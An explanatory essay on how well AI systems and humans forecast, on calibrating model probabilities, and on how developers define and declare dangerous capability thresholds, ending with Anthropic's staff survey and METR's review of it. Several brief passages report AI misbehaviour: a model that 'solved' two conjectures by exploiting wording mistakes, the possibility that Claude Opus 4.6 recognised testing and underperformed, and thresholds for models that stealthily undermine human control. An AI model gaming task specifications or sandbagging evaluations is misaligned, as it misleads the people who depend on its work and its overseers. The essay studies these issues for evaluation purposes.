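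The Canadian analysts' cases varied more than rain forecasters' cases, and the analysts usually had to wait longer for outcomes. They still distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, and their errors were mostly in the size of the probabilities. We would expect this if expertise helps people sort cases but they learn which probabilities to assign only from feedback, although one agency's record is weak support for a general rule.

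### Language models against skilled humans

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers can build large records for them in months. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Computers generate the "dataset" questions from statistics such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and platforms such as Metaculus, and more often concern one-off events. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, still outperformed every model.

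Abaluck reanalysed the ForecastBench data in June 2026. Humans had answered its questions only in July 2024, so he used two older models to place the 2024 humans and the 2025–26 models on one scale. He could do this because GPT-4.1 had kept a steady lead of about 0.015 over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the six rounds that both entered. He also chose the best model of each round from its earlier results, because a round winner's lead is partly luck. The best models had improved significantly since 2024. They were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters.

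A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result more favourable to language models. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search for recent news. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%, so their gaps were also not statistically significant, though they were less consistent with parity. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

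Abaluck's lower estimate doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the ForecastBench tournament admits systems with search tools, special training and several models, which can do better than one model alone. But both comparisons rely on the human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, written before the July results, objected that this is an extrapolation rather than a direct contest. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes the point and says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

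Metaculus gives the same questions to humans and bots in the same season, which avoids the problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome, so zero is a tie. The last column below converts each average score into the percentage by which the Pros' probability for the outcome typically exceeded the bots'.

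| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Pros' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had won by a statistically significant margin in three of the four seasons up to mid-2025, so the bots have narrowed the gap considerably. But Pros still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. The result also depended on which bots were chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

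An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, in September 2026. Aldous's simulations give reason to treat one win in a large field as weak evidence of skill. But Hindustan Times reports that AIs also took second and fifth place, which is harder to attribute to luck.

The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But none of these comparisons separately reports how often events happened after an AI forecast of 40% or 60%. Forecasters with equal scores can differ in calibration, so the comparisons don't show whether people can take a model's mid-range probabilities literally.

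### Why models avoid extreme values

Many language models give probabilities too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a model giving 60% to events whose true probability is about 85%. When an outcome is certain, models often give 95%, with the explanation that something unexpected might happen. Alur and colleagues suspect that the cause is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that people prefer, since raters may prefer caution to confident mistakes. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

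Most of the worsening in the Brier score comes from underconfident forecasts in the middle of the scale. Forecasting 60% when the chance is 85% adds 0.0625 to the expected score, while forecasting 95% for a certain event adds only 0.0025.

The usual remedy is Platt scaling, which changes every probability *p* to a new value *p\** by the rule

log(*p\** / (1 − *p\**)) = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*.

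Researchers choose the *a* and *b* in Platt scaling that would have given the best logarithmic score on a set of settled questions. Guthrie and Franck's recalibration rule is the same formula written in odds, so *a* controls the spread of the forecasts and *b* shifts them all. Alur and colleagues show that when *b* is zero, it becomes the extremising formula for groups. In their system, several AI agents search the news separately, another investigates their disagreements, and Platt scaling is the last step.

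Platt scaling can greatly improve calibration. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to seven models' probabilities, fitting the parameters *a* and *b* separately for each model and scientific field. Calibration error fell by a factor of 5.1 to 10.9 in the four models without extra training, and by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 in the three with extra training.

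The correction hardly changed discrimination, because it kept the forecasts within each field in the same order. The area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.003. After the correction, Qwen3 without extended reasoning had a Brier score of 0.2315, with a miscalibration of only 0.0043 but a discrimination of only 0.0214. By Murphy's formula, a constant forecast of the base rate would have scored about 0.249, so this model's answers were only slightly more useful than that constant forecast, even though they were well calibrated.

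The correction can also make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed version with *a* equal to the square root of 3 and no shift, which turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81% and 80% into 92%. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542, even though the forecasts were averages over several answers, which are often too timid in a way that stretching can correct. The models' answers also became less consistent with one another. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the two add up to 120% before the correction and 134% after it.

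Whether to stretch the forecasts depends on the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that its system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. It fits one *a* and *b* to all the questions, then allows a separate shift for each source, with a penalty that keeps the shifts small unless the data support them. The evaluation may overstate how well the method works, because the data used for fitting could still include forecasts of the test question made on other dates. A fairer test would fit the correction on one set of questions and apply it to different ones, as anyone using it for a new warning would have to do.

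### A model's forecasts of its own success

Warnings about AI capabilities concern what a model can do. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict this itself, using open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. In August 2026 the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproved conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success and then attempted them all, with work continuing until 1 September.

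The main analysis covers 87 of the conjectures. Eight of the others had already been solved when the model gave its probabilities, and three made no clear claim that could be true or false. For the remaining two, the model found answers that exploited mistakes in the wording. One question, for example, allowed a certain quantity to be zero, in which case its equation imposed no real condition. The answers were correct for the questions as written but did not solve the problems mathematicians cared about, so the researchers did not count them.

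The model's average stated probability on the 87 problems was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It produced nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

For 78 of the 87 problems, the model's stated probability of success was in the middle of the scale, from 50% to 79%. These probabilities averaged 59%, but the model solved only 6 of the 78 problems, or 8%. Its Brier score over all 87 problems was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. A forecaster who knew the base rate of 10% and gave it for every problem would have scored 0.093.

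Splitting the score using the table's five groups gives a miscalibration of about 0.267 and a discrimination of about 0.010. Discrimination is small partly because successes were rare, which leaves little variation to explain. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the success rate, was 0.71. A mathematician with limited time could have used the model's ranking of the problems, since it solved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70.

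The ranking is based on only nine successes, so the standard error of that area is about 0.10. The successes were not all separate, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger. Khaitan and colleagues calculate that if the stated probabilities were right and the problems independent, the probability of nine or fewer solutions would be about 10⁻²⁴. Dependence between problems makes that exact figure meaningless, but it can hardly explain a shortfall of 45 solutions. The outcomes are also unusually reliable because the researchers had a computer program check the proofs, although some proofs assume a few geometric facts.

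The way the model picked the problems probably explains part of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it considers 10,000 conjectures and can solve 100 of them. It assigns a success probability of at least 50% to half of the solvable ones and to 4% of the rest. If it lists the conjectures rated at least 50%, the list contains 50 it can solve and 396 it cannot, a success rate of 11%. A forecaster can be fairly good at recognising solvable problems and still produce a list like this, because unsolvable problems are much more common. The same effect would arise if a developer asked a model to name the dangerous tasks it could probably perform and then tested only those.

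The study included only problems that the model rated at 50% or higher, so it cannot show whether a stated 30% would have been accurate. This leaves more than half of the middle of the scale untested. The study also covers only one model and one branch of mathematics.

These forecasts needed a large shift downwards. Stretching them away from 50% would have made them worse. For example, the fixed correction described above would have turned 62% into 70%. Fitting Platt scaling to the averages in the table gives an *a* of about 1.4 and a *b* of about −3.1, which turns 52.5% into 5% and 82.5% into 28%. With so few successes, another set of problems could give quite different values.

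### Agreement on 10%

Language models give surprisingly similar answers when asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers this question, using the wording of a survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

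| Group | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' 241 answers were almost the same, but the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include published surveys of experts. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by the training that developers use to influence models' behaviour. If so, the 241 answers may provide little more evidence than a single answer would, as with the forecasters in the second section who had all read the same test report.

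The models' agreement cannot show that they are calibrated without outcomes to check against, and there are none here. They could all say 10% when the right answer was 1% or 50%. The eventual outcome would not help much either, because all the models answered the same single question. If the catastrophe never happens, the evidence will favour a forecast of 1% over one of 10% by only 99 to 90.

Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher. Estimates rose with price, from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to ability, so the higher estimates may reflect information that less capable models lack, or they may equally reflect differences in training. Neither pattern is evidence of calibration. Newer models may agree more because their developers trained them on more of the same material.

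### Whether a good record carries over

People who issue warnings about new dangers usually have no record on those dangers, so listeners must decide how much to trust their record on other subjects. Alur and colleagues say that, among humans, superforecasting ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to another, and that subject experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field. The Metaculus community scored 0.126 on questions of all kinds and 0.207 on the 64 AI questions, where lower scores are better. This gap is only weak evidence that the community was less skilled at forecasting AI, because the AI questions may have been harder and the two scores may use forecasts made at different stages between a question's opening and its resolution.

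The opposite errors on Polymarket and DBnomics questions suggest that calibration is especially difficult to transfer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 70% on two kinds of question, when the true chances are 80% for the first kind and 60% for the second. Researchers who know the outcomes only for the first kind would train the model to give 80%. On the second kind, where they can't check the forecasts, this correction would increase the error from 10 points to 20 and the expected Brier penalty from 0.01 to 0.04.

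Language models can also fail to discriminate between events that will happen and events that won't. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances. When GPT-5.4 chose the method behind an advance from several options, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss and worse than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no. It also expected advances to appear an average of 9.5 months later than they did.

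One question was whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a certain type of drug strengthens pain relief from morphine in mice without worsening its side effects. GPT-5.4 rated this unlikely because it was so specific, but researchers did show it. The model then answered yes to an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen pain relief. Such pairs are a hard test, because even an expert might struggle to guess which of two detailed results an unpublished experiment would produce. The six models are also older than the systems that matched superforecasters, and they did better when Wu and colleagues let them search for information from before the advance. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat knowledge of biology as evidence that a model, or a biologist, can forecast developments in the field.

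The form of a question matters as well as its subject. Many warnings are conditional, such as a forecast of what will happen if a developer releases a model without extra safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test, from about a year before the post, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post in late 2026 thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually. The institute was preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

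A strong record on ordinary questions shows that a forecaster can follow the news, use base rates and state probabilities consistently, which should help with almost any subject. It is much weaker evidence that a 40% warning about an unfamiliar danger is well calibrated. To judge that, an evaluator needs settled forecasts on closely related questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that research on when AI will match humans across most valuable work still lacks such forecasts.

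## What counts as crossing a dangerous capability threshold

AI developers currently control most of the process that determines whether a warning about a capability threshold came true. They write the thresholds, run many of the tests and announce the results.

### The current definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the High and Critical levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of Anthropic's equivalent, version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy from April 2026, with other developers' thresholds. That version has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and one for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's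 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Version 3.1, from April 2026, is the newest listed on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer | Level | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats |
| OpenAI | Critical, biology and chemistry | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
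| OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| OpenAI | Critical, self-improvement | A new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" of 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Help towards damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" |
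| Anthropic | Automated AI research | "Double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Help to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", with harm on the same scale |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

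Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy left the level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

Several of these definitions compare what people can do with the model to what they could do without it. OpenAI's biological baseline is the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. A judge therefore has to estimate how far a novice would have got with older tools. Abaluck's "substantial contributing factor" was hard to settle for the same reason.

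Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, which are meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. The company can base these thresholds on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If it finds that the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. A question about an alert threshold should therefore specify which version of the threshold applies.

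Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels for risks that appear earlier. A model reaches one of these levels if its reasoning and stealth are good enough that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Whether a model crosses this threshold therefore depends partly on what the testers know, so better tests could put an unchanged model back below it.

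### Who declares a crossing

Test results matter a lot in these decisions, but people have to interpret them. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations and expert assessments as grounds for the statement about Astra. At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether a deployment's remaining risk is acceptable, and the company concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

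According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, one team tested several versions of each model from different points in training, and a second team criticised its report. Anthropic counted scores achieved by any version, so the assessment could reflect abilities that the released model showed less strongly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the decision. Anthropic has also surveyed staff about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a chemical or biological threshold. It asks instead for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe.

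*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because the policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The policies also often left unclear who had the final say. Both problems matter to anyone trying to settle a forecast, although the review predates the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies and its scores rest on the reviewers' judgement.

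### Ability, test results and declarations

A forecast that "Model X will cross the cyber threshold" could mean that the model will have the ability, that tests will indicate it does, or that the developer will declare that the threshold has been crossed. Often, some of these happen without the others.

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic made no such declaration about Mythos Preview because its policy had no cyber threshold. Ranking the two models by these declarations would therefore have reversed their order on this test.

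Testers can miss an ability through bad luck. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow, which can be measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. On this test, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never succeeds within the limit might therefore succeed above it.

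Even when people agree about what a model can do, the wording of a threshold can leave it unclear whether the model has crossed it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that CB-2, taken "at face value", described help that this model and "many models already" give. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross CB-2, because the literal reading didn't match the risk that the policy was meant to address, and it expected to revise the wording. Judges could therefore settle a forecast about CB-2 as yes based on the definition or as no based on Anthropic's decision.

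### Precautionary designations

In a precautionary designation, a developer treats a model as above a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a "precautionary, provisional action". Its policy at the time required these stricter protections for models able to help people with basic technical knowledge make weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had passed that threshold but could not rule out that further testing would show it had. The model did better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and experts probing it for dangerous behaviour found more cause for concern. Several outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

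OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice the help described in the threshold. It treated GPT-5 the same way the following month.

Applying stricter safeguards as a precaution is sensible when tests are inconclusive and a mistake could do serious harm, but it is a poor way to decide what a model can do. Even careful readers can confuse the two. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4 as having "crossed" CB-1, with "precautionary" in brackets, although Anthropic had said it had not determined whether the model crossed that threshold. If a forecasting question had been only whether Claude Opus 4 would "reach ASL-3", it would have resolved as yes without anyone establishing what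 the model could do.

### The effect on calibration

Suppose forecasters give each of 1,000 models a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability, and 300 of the models have it. Developers declare that 285 of those 300 (95%) have crossed the threshold. As a precaution, they also declare that 210 of the other 700 (30%) have crossed it. In total, they declare crossings for 495 models, or 49.5%.

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated for ability, but an evaluator who counts declarations will think they are almost 20 points too low. By the calibration test formula in the fourth section, about 46 independent forecasts would give her an 80% chance of rejecting them as miscalibrated, and more data would only make her more confident in this mistake.

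If *q* is the share of models that truly cross, the share declared is

0.95*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*) = 0.30 + 0.65*q*.

| Forecast and true share | Share declared |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% |
| 30% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% |

When forecasts are scored against declarations, correct forecasts below about 86% look too low, with the largest errors at the bottom of the scale. The forecaster also seems worse at telling models apart. Models she gives 10% and 90% differ by 80 points in how often they actually cross the threshold, but by only 52 points in how often they are declared to have crossed it.

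When forecasts are scored against developers' declarations, even a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts of what the developer will announce, not of whether the model has the ability. A forecaster who says 30% and is right about ability gets an average Brier score of 0.288. One who says 49.5%, because she knows how cautious developers are, gets a better score of 0.250. Someone who needs to know whether the model is dangerous could easily misread her forecast, because only 285 of the 495 declared models, or 58%, have the ability.

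An evaluator who knew both error rates could calculate the true share by subtracting 0.30 from the declared share and dividing by 0.65, but she will rarely know them. If 49.5% of models were declared, the true share would be 39% at a precautionary rate of 20% and 17% at a rate of 40%. To estimate that rate, she would have to find out which declared models lacked the ability, which is the original problem.

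The calculation also assumes that developers choose at random which harmless models to declare. In practice, developers declare models as a precaution in response to evidence, so they are most likely to do so when the probability is in the middle of the scale. If a developer declared every model it thought had more than a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, all of its 30% warnings would be followed by declarations, even if 70% of those models were harmless.

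Voiding precautionary cases doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that developers had firm evidence for 100 of the 285 crossings they declared and acted as a precaution on the other 185. Removing those 185 and the 210 harmless models leaves 605 cases, of which 100 count as crossings. The observed frequency is now 17%, so the same 30% forecasts look far too high. It is better to ask separately whether the developer will apply stricter safeguards and whether an agreed test will show the ability, and to score each answer against its own outcome.

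### Numerical thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that outsiders can check and compare across companies. For AI research, they propose that a model crosses the threshold when it causes progress to run at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months.

The figure comes from reconciling OpenAI's Critical level with Anthropic's threshold. Doubling the rate of progress for a year, as in Anthropic's threshold, produces one extra year of ordinary progress. OpenAI's fivefold rate produces four extra months of progress every month, so the same total takes three months. Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit either threshold.

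To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in a single score, and divide the rise in a developer's score by the time between its models. They applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index:

- **Past trend:** Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138, 357 days later. That is 16.4 points a year.
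- **Recent progress:** Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview scored 161, 134 days later. That is 43.6 points a year.
- **Ratio:** 43.6 divided by 16.4 is 2.66, well below 5.

Claude Opus 4.6 came between these two models, 61 days before Mythos Preview. Using it as the starting point breaks the three-month minimum, and the ratio is still too low at 3.29. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a published chart, so the scores may be slightly wrong. Small errors hardly matter here, because Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

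The calculation gives a clear answer that anyone with the scores can reproduce, but that answer is less useful for judging whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold. Progress at 2.66 times the trend for a full year would exceed Anthropic's doubling, and could cross its threshold if automation was the cause, but it would not reach the proposed fivefold rate. The two thresholds require equal extra progress only at the speeds and durations used to derive them.

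The index also can't show why progress accelerated. A developer might have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress is worrying whatever its cause. That is a fair reason for precautions, but it changes the question from whether AI is automating research to whether progress is fast. They also acknowledge that a developer could delay a release to lower its measured rate, since outsiders often don't know when a model became available internally.

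Under the proposed rule for cyber risk, stricter safeguards apply once a model completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. The computing limit, the software around the model and the number of attempts are fixed in advance. A single success always puts the lower end of the interval above zero, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. A model with a 5% success rate would cross the threshold 40% of the time in a test with ten attempts and 92% of the time with fifty.

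Anterola and colleagues also tried to express cyber thresholds as expected harm, by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage from each success. They estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Measuring expected harm would suit Google DeepMind's definition, but most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and the calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. They therefore don't base the proposed cyber threshold on this figure.

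They did not find a usable number for biology. Making and releasing a biological weapon involves several stages, from choosing an agent to spreading it, and existing tests mostly cover the early ones. Leading models score about 52% on a virology test where experts average about 22%. Yet experts who assessed attack plans made with help from Mythos Preview found none that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. A threshold set at expert performance on the virology test would be easy to check, but models would cross it without anyone having shown that they could help a novice through the laboratory work.

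It is harder to set a clear threshold with more realistic trials. Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' written protocols and used a twofold improvement as a signal. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Claude Opus 4.5, while evaluators judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

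Numbers are most useful for settling forecasts about test results and deciding when to investigate further. They cannot yet replace expert judgement about whether a model has a dangerous capability, especially in biology, where the easiest things to measure may have little to do with what stops an attacker.

### Gaps in testing and late detection

AI systems can cross even a precise threshold long before anyone notices. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that AI systems move up it by one point per time step. In the model, evaluators test different parts of the scale and estimate the danger as the highest level any test detects.

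The chance that evaluators have missed a crossing depends on the tests' sensitivity, added up over the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. If that total is *S*, the chance of a miss is *e*^(−*S*). With a threshold at 5, a system at 10 and a constant sensitivity of 0.5 per point, *S* is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is 8%. If the system is only at 6, *S* is 0.5 and the chance is 61%, because few tests could have detected the crossing by then.

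Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with one a quarter as sensitive. They then reduce the sensitivity of both sets to a very low level above 6, as might happen if evaluators had no time to write harder tests.

| Tests | Crossings never noticed | Average delay when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | Almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
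| Strong up to 6, very few above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to 6, very few above | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average delay in the last row is shorter than for tests that are weak throughout only because it excludes the many crossings that nobody notices. If the threshold lies above the range that the tests cover well, evaluators miss more than 80% of crossings. Putting most of the tests above the threshold gives evaluators a good chance of eventually detecting a crossing, but little warning as systems approach the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level and harder tests for later systems.

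The numbers are illustrative, and real abilities don't fall on a single scale. In the model, tests also never give false alarms, so it covers only missed crossings, the opposite problem from precautionary designations. If 30% of systems cross and evaluators miss 40% of the crossings, only 18% of systems will appear to have crossed, and correct 30% forecasts will look too high. If, as a precaution, developers also declared 17% of the systems that lack the ability, the two errors would cancel out and the total would return to about 30%. The forecasts would then look calibrated, although only about 60% of the declared systems would have the ability.

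Warnings with a deadline can be scored wrongly when evidence arrives late, even if evaluators eventually find every crossing. If a forecaster correctly says that a model will cross the threshold by December, the question can still be settled against her if the evidence arrives in February. One solution is to keep the December version of the model and let later tests of it change the answer. The question should state how long such tests can count and which tools testers may use, because software that didn't exist in December might let the model do things it couldn't have done then.

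## Staff surveys on whether a model has crossed a threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and it based the decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The threshold, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Automated tests were no longer much help because the model had passed the limits Anthropic set on most of them. On one test, the model used an experimental set of tools to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic treated a 300-fold gain as equal to about 40 hours of expert work.

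The survey is the clearest published case of a developer asking people for the probability that a model is near a threshold.

### The question and the answers

Anthropic asked staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tooling and scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) could make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. The first answer below is quoted from the survey, and the other two follow Anthropic's summary.

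| Answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible with the model's existing tools and access | 2 |

Several of the last five had given inconsistent answers. Some thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, and some said it hardly improved their own productivity. Anthropic therefore contacted all five. According to the system card, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

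The same system card also says that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, repeats the claim without mentioning the five initial answers. It also omits the word "modest", which the survey used to describe the tooling improvements. This makes the claim stronger, because respondents then appear to expect little from three months of any improvements, not just modest ones.

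One of the five never directly answered the question a second time, according to a review of the risk report by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" the first time, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted that answer as a no. Anthropic's explanation may be right, but it is a reason to record the answer as missing.

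### What the answers can support

Suppose that the five higher answers all meant 50% or more. The lowest possible average comes from putting the other 11 people at 0% and these five at exactly 50%:

(11 × 0% + 5 × 50%) / 16 = 16%.

The highest comes from putting the 11 just below 50% and the five at 100%:

(11 × 50% + 5 × 100%) / 16 = 66%.

The first answers therefore allow any average between about 16% and 66%. They cannot separate a modest risk from a likely event.

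That range takes the five answers at face value, but Anthropic's account gives reason to doubt them. Someone who had an easier threshold in mind may have put the chance that the model had crossed the actual one at 5%. Still, using the answers given after the follow-up doesn't narrow the range much.

| Answers used | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, with all five at 50% or more | 16% | 66% |
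| First answers, with the two "already possible" answers at 100% | 22% | 66% |
| After the follow-up, with 15 below 50% and one missing | 0% | 53% |

The follow-up moved the range down without making the survey more precise. All 16 people would have ticked the same box whether they thought the chance was 45% or 0.5%. Someone who wanted stronger safeguards once the probability reached 10% would act at 45% but not at 0.5%.

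Anthropic could reply that the survey wasn't designed to estimate a probability. The company had set no pass mark in advance, but broadly expected that if a model was over the threshold, many staff across most kinds of work would answer positively. Answer options that each cover a wide range of probabilities are good enough for detecting a belief that most of the staff share. But the risk report listed the survey result as evidence that the model was far from automating research, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". Unanimous agreement that the chance is below 50% doesn't support that conclusion.

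### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rated each of its objections by severity. METR called an objection significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without changing the main conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the review.

METR rated the wide answer boxes as a significant problem. It suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. If all 16 people had ticked the <1% box, their average would have been below 1%, and the survey would have been evidence that the staff thought the probability was very low.

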